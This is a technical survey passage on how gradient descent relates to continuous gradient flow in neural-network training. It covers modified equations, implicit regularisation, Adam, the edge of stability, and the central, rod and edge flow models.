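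In other measurements, gradient descent also stayed close to gradient flow. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a gap between the two of no more than 1% of the size of the parameter vector, much of it arising early in training. Orvieto and Lucchi trained a classifier with a non-convex loss to separate the digits 3 and 5, and compared its training path with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solution of the flow. The gap was proportional to the learning rate and did not keep growing with the number of updates. Stronger regularisation, which adds positive curvature, made the gap shrink faster late in training.

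### The fit below the stability limit

The most useful predictor of how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow is whether the sharpness S is below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that on many networks, though not all, gradient descent tracks a Runge–Kutta solution of the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

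*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* reports an experiment with a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network was trained with η = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The flow approximated gradient descent well for about 2,900 updates, until the sharpness reached the threshold of 200. After that, the distance between their parameters grew large. In Elkabetz and Cohen's experiments the threshold was 2,000, and the sharpness of their small networks on MNIST may never have approached it.

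At practical learning rates, this good fit often covers only the early part of training. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below 2 divided by the sharpness throughout training, the learning rate would have to be less than 0.0009, which they consider unreasonably small for standard networks on this dataset. Above this threshold, equations that account for the oscillations follow gradient descent much more closely. On three architectures, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) found that these equations stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the iterates than a flow that ignores the oscillations.

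Nobody has yet explained why plain gradient flow matches gradient descent so closely below the threshold. *Central Flows* points out that the known error bounds are far too pessimistic, because they grow exponentially with time at a rate set by the most negative eigenvalue. The Vision Transformer's 2,900 updates at η = 0.01 amount to a time of 29. If its smallest eigenvalue had been −1 throughout, the bound would have allowed early errors to grow by a factor of exp(29), or about four trillion. Correction terms for the finite learning rate improve the fit only slightly in this phase, so they do not explain the close match.

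Elkabetz and Cohen's result on curvature is a partial answer, but it assumes initialisation near zero and homogeneous activations, which a standard Vision Transformer does not have. Another possible reason is that the bound assumes the worst direction at every moment. Local errors tend to be largest along strongly curved directions, and later updates damp them if the curvature is positive. Establishing this explanation would require showing that little of the error spreads into directions of negative curvature over thousands of updates.

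## Correcting the equation for a finite learning rate

Backward error analysis describes the path that gradient descent takes, whereas an error bound only limits how far that path can be from gradient flow. The analysis keeps the discrete steps as they are and changes the differential equation so that its exact solution passes through the steps, or at least closer to them. Numerical analysts call the new equation a modified equation.

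As an example, *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) applies Euler's method with a step of 1 to the equation dx/dt = kx. Each step multiplies x by 1 + k, whereas the exact solution multiplies it by exp(k). The Euler points all lie on the solution of a different equation, dx/dt = x ln(1 + k). For k = 0.1, the method therefore solves the equation with growth rate ln(1.1) ≈ 0.0953 exactly at each step, but only approximates the one with rate 0.1.

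The technique is much older than its use in deep learning. As *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts, it explains why some solvers for mechanical systems preserve a slightly altered energy for a very long time, even though they solve the original equation only approximately.

### The first correction

For gradient descent, let the modified equation be dw/dt = −∇L(w) + ηf₁(w), where f₁ is unknown. After a time η, its solution has moved from w to

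w − η∇L + η²(f₁ + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³.

One gradient descent update ends at w − η∇L, so the bracket has to be zero, which gives f₁ = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f₁ is also −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇L‖². The modified equation is therefore gradient flow on a modified loss:

dw/dt = −∇[L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²]

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) introduced this result to deep learning. The correction reduces the local error from order η² to order η³, and the global error over a fixed time from order η to order η².

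Gradient descent uses the gradient from the start of a step for the whole step. Where the surface curves up, the gradient shrinks during the step, so gradient descent gets ahead of the flow, and the extra term speeds the flow up to match. Where the surface curves down, the gradient grows, so gradient descent lags behind, and the extra term slows the flow. On the saddle ½(x² − y²) with η = 0.1, gradient flow reached y = 1.484 at time 5 and gradient descent reached 1.174. The modified equation reaches 1.156, which removes about 94% of the gap.

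Further terms follow in the same way. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, give the next one as

−η²(⅓H²∇L + (1/12)∇³L[∇L, ∇L]),

where ∇³L contains the third derivatives. This term is generally not the gradient of any function, so the idea of a modified loss only works for the first correction. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, make the same point about gradient descent with momentum.

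Adding more terms does not always help, because the full series usually diverges. Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem that stopping the series at the right term leaves an exponentially small error if the learning rate is below CR/M, where M bounds the gradient within a distance R of the starting point and C is a constant. They did not calculate this limit for a real network, but they argue from their experiments that many commonly used learning rates fall below it.

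### What "implicit regularisation" means

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty to the loss to favour some solutions over others. Plain gradient descent adds no penalty, and each update uses only ∇L. Barrett and Dherin call the term (η/4)‖∇L‖² implicit because it appears only in the continuous description of the steps.

They illustrate its effect with a model that has two parameters, a and b, and predicts abx from an input x. For one example with x = 1 and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve it ends. Gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)² at each update, so with a moderate learning rate it ends where a and b are closer in size. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which is smaller there, so gradient descent finds a flatter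 minimum than gradient flow.

Along the solution of the modified equation, a² − b² decays at the rate η(1 − ab)², which matches the discrete shrinkage to leading order. In Barrett and Dherin's simulations, larger learning rates led to minima with smaller parameters, and gradient descent followed the modified flow more closely than the original one.

Every local minimum of L is still a local minimum of the modified loss, because the implicit penalty on ‖∇L‖² is zero wherever the gradient is zero. An ordinary penalty, such as one on the size of the parameters, moves the minima. Barrett and Dherin note that the implicit penalty does not help gradient descent to escape from a poor local minimum. It changes the path that gradient descent takes, which affects the result only if training could end at more than one minimum.

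The theorem also covers only a single step. Barrett and Dherin predict that many small corrections add up to a flatter end point, and their experiments support this. Whether a flatter end point improves accuracy on new data is a separate question.

### Where the correction breaks down

On the quadratic loss ½λx², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each update. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, an exponential curve passes exactly through these points, and its decay rate is

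−ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

Gradient flow keeps only λ, and the modified loss adds ηλ²/2. The table shows the factor by which each equation multiplies x in the time of one update.

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | With the first correction | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 | 0.160 |
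| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

The corrections work well at the top of the table but make the match worse at the bottom. At ηλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single update, which a differential equation could match only with an infinite decay rate. Above 1, x changes sign at every update, so no real decay rate fits, even though gradient descent remains stable until ηλ = 2. A real curve through these points would have to cross x = 0, but the gradient is zero there, so a solution of any of these equations would stop.

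Rosca and colleagues point out that on a quadratic with a minimum, the modified equation predicts convergence wherever the series is truncated, even when gradient descent diverges, because every term adds to the decay rate.

### The principal flow

Rosca and colleagues solve this problem with complex numbers. At every order in η, they keep only the terms that contain first and second derivatives of the loss, and then add up the whole series. The result, which they call the principal flow, is

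dw/dt = Σᵢ [ln(1 − ηλᵢ)/(ηλᵢ)] (uᵢᵀ∇L)uᵢ,

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian. For plain gradient flow the square bracket would be −1, and with the first correction it would be −(1 + ηλᵢ/2).

When ηλ exceeds 1, the logarithm of the negative number 1 − ηλ is ln(ηλ − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part rotates x through half a turn in the complex plane during each update, so x passes around zero instead of through it. In the valley at η = 0.019, where ηλ = 1.9, the solution starts at x = 1, reaches about 0.95i halfway through the update and ends at −0.9, the same point as gradient descent. The real part, ln(ηλ − 1), is negative for ηλ between 1 and 2 and positive above 2, so the principal flow's oscillations shrink or grow at the same learning rates as those of gradient descent.

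This match is exact only for quadratics. On other losses, the omitted third and higher derivatives can matter. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the principal flow no longer followed the path of gradient descent when the sharpness was far above 2/η. Adding one third-derivative term restored the general shape of the path.

On a small network with two inputs, the principal flow followed gradient descent more closely than the other flows over a few updates, but errors built up when the sharpness exceeded 2/η. Gradient descent always has real parameters. The principal flow's parameters return to real values at the end of each update on a quadratic, but they need not on other losses. Simulating the flow for a large network also takes too much computation, because each step requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning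 with Central Flows* adds that the principal flow cannot track the long-term path at the edge of stability.

### Deriving the correction from the error

Miyagawa's *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* arrives at a modified equation by another route. It adds an unknown counter term, −ηξ(w), to gradient flow and works out the local error of one update. The counter term cancels this error if

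ξ(w(t)) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) w″(t + ηs) ds.

The acceleration w″ depends on ξ, so ξ appears on both sides of the equation. Miyagawa solves it with a power series in η. The first term is ½H∇L, and the later terms are those of ordinary backward error analysis. Unlike the principal flow, the series keeps the third and higher derivatives of L and uses only real numbers, so truncating it does not solve the problem that arises when ηλ > 1.

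The counter term can change a prediction completely. Some layers are scale-invariant, meaning that their output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by the same positive number. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so a straight step along it always makes the vector slightly longer. With weight decay, gradient flow shrinks these weights to zero, but in gradient descent the lengthening balances the decay. Miyagawa's equation reproduces this balance because it includes the counter term.

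The construction also estimates the discretisation error, whereas Elkabetz and Cohen's result bounds it from above. To leading order, the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent is the sum of ½η²H∇L over the updates. Miyagawa reports that this estimate agrees well with the observed gap for a network trained with η = 0.01.

However, the estimate holds for a fixed number of updates as η shrinks. Over a fixed time, the number of updates grows, and the estimate leaves out how later updates amplify or shrink earlier errors. On the saddle with η = 0.1, the estimated gap in y at time 5 is 0.07, but the true gap is 0.31.

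### Mini-batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the first correction to mini-batch training. They divide the training set into m mini-batches and follow one epoch, in which training uses each mini-batch exactly once. Let Lₖ be the loss on mini-batch k and Hₖ its Hessian. To second order in η, the epoch moves the parameters from w to

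w − mη∇L + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼ∇Lₖ.

The double sum is there because each update starts from a point that the earlier updates have already moved. It depends on the order of the mini-batches. In the average over all possible orders, each pair contributes half the time in each order, so the double sum becomes

½m²H∇L − ½Σₖ Hₖ∇Lₖ.

Gradient flow over the same time, mη, already produces the part with m². The modified equation has to supply only the rest, which gives the modified loss

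L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖².

The last term penalises differences between the mini-batch gradients. Unlike the full-batch penalty, it can move the minima, because the mini-batch gradients can be large at a minimum of L even though they cancel. The global minima stay in place if the network can fit every example, since all the mini-batch gradients are then zero there. For small mini-batches of B examples, the expected size of the penalty is proportional to η/B.

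The result describes the average over all orderings of the mini-batches, and a single run can deviate from it. But Smith and colleagues found that if a second epoch goes through the same mini-batches in reverse, the deviations cancel to this order in η, and the run follows the modified flow without any averaging.

The analysis also requires mη to be small, which the authors call an extreme approximation. With 400 updates per epoch and η = 0.1, mη is 40, so the terms that the analysis leaves out may be as important as those it keeps.

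### Adam

Adam rescales the gradient in the same way as AdamW. The parameter β₁ sets the memory of the averaged gradient in the numerator, and β₂ sets the memory of the averaged squared gradient in the denominator. Values closer to 1 give a longer memory. A small constant ε under the square root prevents division by zero.

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the first correction for this method. Without the correction, and after the first few updates of full-batch training, each parameter moves at the velocity −∇ⱼL/√((∇ⱼL)² + ε). If the gradient entries are much larger than √ε, as they usually are for most of training, every parameter moves at nearly the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. The correction then replaces L in the numerator with

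L + (η/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)]‖∇L‖₁,

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1999 = −1980. The sign is the opposite of that for gradient descent, so the correction works against the reduction of the gradient.

When gradients are shrinking, the old, larger gradients in the numerator's average lengthen the step, while those in the denominator's average shorten it. The denominator usually has the longer memory, so its effect is stronger. If the gradients become much smaller than √ε, as can happen late in training, the denominator is almost constant. The correction then becomes a positive penalty on ‖∇L‖², as in gradient descent with momentum.

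Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the corrected equation stays within Cη² of Adam over a fixed time if the derivatives of each mini-batch loss are bounded up to fourth order. The constant C grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the guarantee is weak for the tiny values of ε in common use. They also acknowledge that the derivatives may not be safely bounded at the edge of stability.

In their experiments with full-batch Adam on CIFAR-10, gradients were larger with a larger β₂ and smaller with a larger β₁, as the formula predicts. They kept β₁ and β₂ fairly close together to avoid large spikes in the loss, which a smooth equation is unlikely to follow.

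The full-batch formula may not carry over to small mini-batches. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) extends the analysis and finds that enough noise reverses the effect of β₂ on the bias towards or away from sharp regions.

### A test on a neural network

*Central Flows* compares full-batch gradient descent with plain gradient flow and with the flow on the modified loss, using a small convolutional network trained with η = 0.01 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. While the sharpness was below 2/η, the modified flow was visibly closer to gradient descent than plain gradient flow was, in parameters, loss and outputs on two examples. The improvement made little practical difference, because plain gradient flow was already accurate.

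Once the sharpness reached 2/η, both flows moved far from gradient descent. Most of the gap arose in this phase, so the first correction explains only a small part of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow on this network. The quadratic example suggests why. At ηλ = 2, gradient descent multiplies x by −1 at each update and keeps oscillating, while gradient flow multiplies it by 0.14 and the modified flow by 0.02. Neither flow contains the oscillations, which in a real network also reduce the sharpness. The authors add that the correction might matter more with momentum, which strengthens it.

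The same paper warns against testing the theory by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. On a quadratic, gradient descent on L + (τ/4)‖∇L‖² multiplies x by 1 − ηλ − ½ητλ², so it becomes unstable at a lower curvature than plain gradient descent. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the stability limit falls from 200 to 78, and in the experiment the network's sharpness settled at about 78. An explicit penalty therefore also changes the oscillations, and any benefit could come from the lower sharpness rather than the effect the modified equation describes.

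Backward error analysis can still help at the edge of stability if the equation follows the midpoints between successive updates, which move smoothly even while the parameters jump from side to side. Regis and Chewi apply the first correction to these midpoints and add a second equation for the size of the jumps. On typical network architectures, the resulting flow follows gradient descent about as accurately as the central flow, which describes the averaged path.

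## The edge of stability and equations for the averaged path

Plain gradient flow and its first correction both stop approximating gradient descent well once the sharpness reaches 2/η, and full-batch training of neural networks usually reaches this value. In experiments that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021, the sharpness rose during early training, a tendency called progressive sharpening. It then hovered at about 2/η while gradient descent oscillated along the most curved direction without diverging. They named this regime the edge of stability. The loss often rose over a few updates but fell over longer periods. Regis and Chewi describe the effect as remarkably robust across architectures, datasets and learning rates.

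### A run that reaches the edge

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* examines the Vision Transformer run described earlier, in which the sharpness reaches the stability limit of 200 at around update 2,900. Gradient descent then starts to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The oscillations grow, as a quadratic approximation predicts, and soon become large enough to raise the training loss.

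On a quadratic, the run would now diverge, but here the sharpness quickly drops below 200 and the oscillations shrink. Progressive sharpening then pushes the sharpness back up, and the cycle repeats. At around update 3,600 a second Hessian eigenvalue reaches 200, and from then on gradient descent oscillates along both eigenvectors. Having several eigenvalues at the limit is more common than having one.

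### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden drop in sharpness in 2023 and called the mechanism self-stabilisation. Suppose that gradient descent oscillates around a centre w̄ along the top eigenvector u. The current parameters are then w̄ + xu, where x alternates in sign, and the gradient there is

∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + terms of order x³,

where S and ∇S are the sharpness and its gradient at w̄.

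The first term moves the centre downhill. The second produces the oscillation, which grows if ηS is above 2. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the standard analysis leaves out. In the Taylor series it is ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu with u held fixed. This gradient equals ∇S because u is the direction that maximises uᵀHu, so rotating u slightly would not change uᵀHu to first order.

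Each update therefore includes a gradient descent step on the sharpness, −½ηx²∇S. The moves along u alternate in sign and largely cancel, but x² is positive on both sides of the valley, so the reductions in sharpness add up. These reductions are negligible while x is small but strong once x is large, so the sharpness rises slowly and falls abruptly.

A loss with two parameters shows the whole cycle. It comes from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

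L(x, y) = ½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y)

Here ε is a small positive number and ζ is a constant. The loss has a valley along x = 0, where the sharpness is y. The term −εy tilts the valley floor so that moving downhill increases y, which produces progressive sharpening. Each update multiplies x by roughly 1 − ηy and changes y by η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the stability limit is y = 6.67. While x is close to zero, y climbs by 0.003 per update. Once y passes 6.67, x alternates in sign and |x| grows. When |x| exceeds √(2ε), about 0.14, y starts to fall. Once y is below 6.67, |x| shrinks again.

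The classical descent guarantee assumes that the sharpness is low. At the edge of stability, the oscillations keep it low through negative feedback.

### Limits for momentum and Adam

Cohen and colleagues extended the finding to momentum and adaptive methods in 2022. Each method has its own stability limit, and training hovers near that limit. Heavy-ball momentum keeps a running average m of the gradients and moves along it:

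m′ = βm + (1 − β)∇L(w), w′ = w − ηm′

On a quadratic with curvature λ, x and m both change sign at every update and keep their size when λ is exactly at the limit. Setting m = −m′ in the first equation gives m′ = (1 − β)λx/(1 + β). The second equation turns x into −x only if ηm′ = 2x, so the limit is

λ = (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β).

For β = 0.9 this is 38/η, which is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. Gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the running average, so the method with momentum stays stable at higher curvature. The factor of 19 assumes that the gradient is multiplied by 1 − β when it is added to m. Without that multiplication, the limit is 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η for the same β.

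Adam also rescales each parameter's update by 1/√ν, where ν is a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling, called the preconditioned sharpness. Its limit is the heavy-ball limit with β₁ in place of β, which is 38/η when β₁ = 0.9. In the experiments of *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, the preconditioned sharpness of networks trained by Adam with this β₁ stayed within a few percent of that limit.

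For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the limit on the preconditioned sharpness is 2/η. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, show a run in which the preconditioned sharpness stays near this value while the ordinary sharpness keeps rising. In adaptive methods, oscillations can also restore stability by enlarging the squared gradients, which raises ν and shortens the steps, so the ordinary sharpness need not fall as far.

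### The central flow

The self-stabilisation cycle is hard to follow update by update. Even with one eigenvalue at the limit, it is sensitive to its starting conditions, and with several it is often chaotic. *Central Flows* describes only the average path.

Let w̄ now be the average of the parameters over neighbouring updates, so that the displacement x averages to zero. Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term xSu but leaves the term with x². If σ² is the average of x², the centre follows

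dw/dt = −[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where one update corresponds to a time η, as before. The remaining problem is to find σ². By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½σ²‖∇S‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is self-stabilisation. In experiments the sharpness stays near 2/η on average, so the two terms must cancel. This happens only if

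σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖².

If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, this formula gives a negative number. No oscillation is needed in that case, so σ² is zero and the path follows gradient flow away from the edge of stability.

Substituting σ² into the equation for the centre gives

dw/dt = −[∇L − (⟨∇S, ∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²)∇S].

The bracket is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed. The central flow therefore moves along the surface where S = 2/η, in the direction of steepest descent within that surface. In Berthier's example with ζ = 0, the gradient of the sharpness on the valley floor is (0, 1) and −∇L is (ε, ε), so σ² = 2ε, which is the value of x² at which y stops changing. The projection removes all motion in y, so the central flow stays at y = 6.67.

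The loss never rises along the central flow, because the projected step is still a descent direction. It falls no faster than under gradient flow from the same point, because the projection discards part of the gradient. The actual iterates oscillate around the central flow, and a displacement x raises their loss by ½Sx². With S = 2/η, the average increase is σ²/η. The measured loss is therefore the steadily falling loss along the central flow plus a contribution from the oscillations.

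When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ² and the equation becomes

dw/dt = −[∇L(w) + ½∇⟨H(w), Σ⟩].

The bracket ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the gradient treats Σ as fixed. Three conditions, which must hold along the whole path, determine Σ:

- No eigenvalue of the Hessian rises above 2/η.
- Σ contains oscillations only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals 2/η.
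- Σ has no negative eigenvalues, as for any covariance matrix.

Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite complementarity problem. Similar problems arise in contact mechanics, where an object slides along a surface it cannot pass through. If every eigenvalue is below 2/η, the solution is Σ = 0 and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

### Accuracy and limits

On the Vision Transformer, the central flow's parameters stayed close to those of gradient descent even after the sharpness reached the limit. The flow also predicted the size of the oscillations. When three Hessian eigenvalues were at the limit, the oscillations looked erratic, but the three nonzero eigenvalues of Σ still matched the measured variances in the corresponding directions. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve on several other architectures trained with squared error.

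The prediction is harder when there are more sharp directions. In a longer run of a small fully connected network, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* reports that the central flow's distance from gradient descent grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and about twofold when a third did. The central flow still remained more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did.

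The derivation in *Central Flows* is heuristic. It doesn't define exactly how long the averaging lasts, and it assumes that the sharpness stays near 2/η because this is what is observed. The paper reports that the flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates. On some problems, higher-order terms also make the flow slightly mispredict Σ, and the errors accumulate. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. These last two problems are more common with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, than with squared error.

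The derivation expands the gradient in a Taylor series around the centre. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off, and the series does not describe a swing that crosses such a point.

The evidence comes from full-batch training of small networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Computing the flow takes much more computation than training the network, because each step requires the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and a solution for Σ.

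### Three timescales

Berthier's paper replaces part of the heuristic argument with a limit in which the central flow should be exact. The usual limit, η → 0, is no help, because 2/η then rises out of reach and training never gets to the edge of stability. Berthier instead keeps η fixed and writes the loss as g + εh. The function g has a valley of equally good minima, and the small term εh tilts the valley floor, as in the two-parameter example. As ε approaches zero, the motion separates into three timescales:

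- The oscillation changes sign at every update.
- The self-stabilisation cycle lasts on the order of 1/√ε updates.
- The drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε updates.

In the example with η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, a small cycle around the steady state lasts about 150 updates, and raising y by 1 on the way to the limit takes about 330. With ε = 0.0001, the cycle lasts about 1,500 updates and the same increase in y takes about 33,000. The typical size of the oscillation shrinks from 0.14 to 0.014. As the cycles become smaller, and shorter compared with the time y takes to drift, the path approaches the central flow.

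The separation also explains the value of σ². For an oscillation of amplitude s along one direction, the intermediate timescale has two equations:

ds/dt = (S − 2/η)s

dS/dt = ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½s²‖∇S‖²

These equations have the form of the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, and their solutions are closed cycles. Over one cycle s returns to its starting value, so the sharpness S must average 2/η. S also returns to its starting value, so s² must average 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖², which is the central flow's σ². The condition that the original derivation took from experiments now follows from the dynamics.

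Berthier describes these results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. They come from the method of multiple scales, which matches terms of the same size but does not bound the terms it leaves out. The analysis also assumes that the limiting path never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Over the slow timescale, the cycles can grow or shrink. In the two-parameter example, they shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and grow if it is below. In neural networks, they consistently seem to shrink when one eigenvalue is at the limit, though Berthier leaves the reason as an open question. When two or more eigenvalues are at the limit, the fluctuations persist. A steady state would need oscillations in several directions with a particular covariance, but the displacement points in only one direction at any moment, so it has to keep changing direction to produce that covariance on average.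 In a network with two hidden layers, Berthier observed that the fluctuations shrank until a second eigenvalue reached the limit and then settled at a larger size.

### Keeping the self-stabilisation cycle

Two other models average over the sign changes but keep the self-stabilisation cycle. Rod flow treats two successive iterates, w̄ + δ and w̄ − δ, as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and half-length. In the first version, Regis and Chewi tracked the outer product δδᵀ, which does not change when δ changes sign.

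Rod flow gives the right answer on the loss L(w) = ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, with S slightly above 2/η and Q positive, where the central flow's constraint does not apply. The minimum at zero is too sharp for gradient descent to settle there, but the curvature falls with distance from zero. Gradient descent can therefore jump back and forth between two points at a distance √((S − 2/η)/Q) from zero, and rod flow has a stable solution with exactly this half-length.

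The first version had trouble at the start of the edge of stability, so Regis and Chewi tested it on neural networks only after the oscillations had settled. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* traces the problem to the slow drift. The distance between successive iterates contains both drift and oscillation, and when the two are of similar size, δδᵀ does not vary smoothly. The new version removes the drift from δ:

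dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + δ) + ∇L(w̄ − δ)]

dδ/dt = ½[∇L(w̄ + δ) − ∇L(w̄ − δ)] − (2/η)δ

The midpoint follows the average gradient at the two ends. For small δ, the second equation is approximately dδ/dt = (H − 2/η)δ, so each component of the oscillation grows if its eigenvalue of H is above 2/η and decays if it is below.

Edge flow, from Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses the same equation for the midpoint but writes δ as xu and gives the direction u and the size x separate equations:

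du/dt = 2[Hu − (uᵀHu)u]

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The first equation turns u towards the top eigenvector. In the second equation, S is the sharpness at the midpoint. Edge flow takes less computation than the central flow, as each integration step needs only two gradients and one Hessian-vector product. But it cannot reproduce the quartic example above. By symmetry the midpoint stays at zero, where the sharpness is above 2/η, so x grows without limit. Marion notes that the derivation does not apply to every loss.

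All of these descriptions need something to start the oscillation. Below the limit, x shrinks exponentially, and if it reached zero it would never grow again. In real training, rounding error prevents this. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* puts this error at about 10⁻⁸ in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and rod flow reproduces the timing of the first cycle only with a similar minimum size for δ. Edge flow also needs a minimum for x. In Berthier's example, the term −εx keeps x away from zero. Without it, and with ε = 0.03, y moves far past the limit before x becomes large, and the correction is then so large that the run diverges.

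Marion uses edge flow to study the spike in the loss that often accompanies the first cycle. While x is still tiny, the sharpness overshoots 2/η. Then x grows rapidly and the midpoint has to turn sharply. On a small network trained on 400 images, integrating the equations with smaller steps removed the spike but left self-stabilisation intact, which suggests that the spike is a discretisation error. A larger minimum for x also reduced the overshoot. Marion therefore proposes adding a little noise along the top eigenvector, or taking smaller steps near the onset, as solvers for stiff equations do. There is no evidence from large-scale training for either remedy.

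### The edge coupling

Central flow and rod flow came from different assumptions, but both follow from a function that Litman introduced in 2026. The edge coupling takes two sets of parameters, w and w′:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), a gradient descent update from w to w′. Setting the gradient with respect to w′ to zero gives an update from w′ back to w. Both gradients vanish only if gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. The critical points of the ordinary loss include only the first case.

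*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* rewrites half of A in terms of the midpoint and half-difference:

Ψ(w̄, δ) = ½[L(w̄ + δ) + L(w̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

The new rod flow moves w̄ down the gradient of Ψ and moves δ up the gradient. To get the central flow, the paper replaces the loss near w̄ with a quadratic approximation and δδᵀ with a general covariance matrix Σ. This turns Ψ into L(w̄) + ½⟨H − (2/η)I, Σ⟩, where I is the identity matrix.

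The midpoint again moves downhill, but Σ must now maximise this expression at every moment. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the maximum is at Σ = 0. If it is above 2/η, the expression has no maximum, because a larger oscillation along the top eigenvector always increases it. The path must therefore stay where S ≤ 2/η. At exactly 2/η, many matrices give the same maximum, and the requirement that S stay at or below 2/η selects one of them.

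The two flows should therefore agree once rod flow is averaged over the self-stabilisation cycle. The paper tested this on a network with two eigenvalues at the limit, where the rod turned back and forth between the two sharp directions. The normalised distance between the rod's covariance and the central flow's Σ was 0.69 for a single update, but 0.06 when the covariance was averaged over about 250 updates.

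The same construction gives central flows for heavy-ball momentum and Adam, and improves the earlier rod flow for Adam. That model, from Regis and Chewi, treats the parameters and the momentum as one combined point, because they change sign together. It treats ν as a smooth variable, because squaring removes the sign changes. However, it also had to start after the onset, and on a fully connected network it worked only up to β₁ = 0.8. The new version starts before the onset and works with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

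### Comparing the models

| | Central flow | Rod flow | Edge flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over | Sign changes and self-stabilisation cycles | Sign changes | Sign changes |
| Finds the oscillation from | The condition S ≤ 2/η | An equation for δ | Equations for direction and size |
| Predicts | Average path, average loss and covariance of the oscillations | Midpoints and the rise and fall of the sharpness | Midpoints, the rise and fall of the sharpness, and loss spikes at the onset |
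| Optimisers tested | Gradient descent, RMSProp, momentum, Adam | Gradient descent, RMSProp, momentum, Adam | Gradient descent |

Marion compared edge flow with gradient descent on four architectures and two losses, and with the central flow on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images. On that network, both flows tracked gradient descent well but stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent. Only edge flow reproduced the first overshoot of the sharpness and the fading oscillation that followed. The timing of its cycles was somewhat off, and it matched gradient descent best when its integration steps were as coarse as those of gradient descent.

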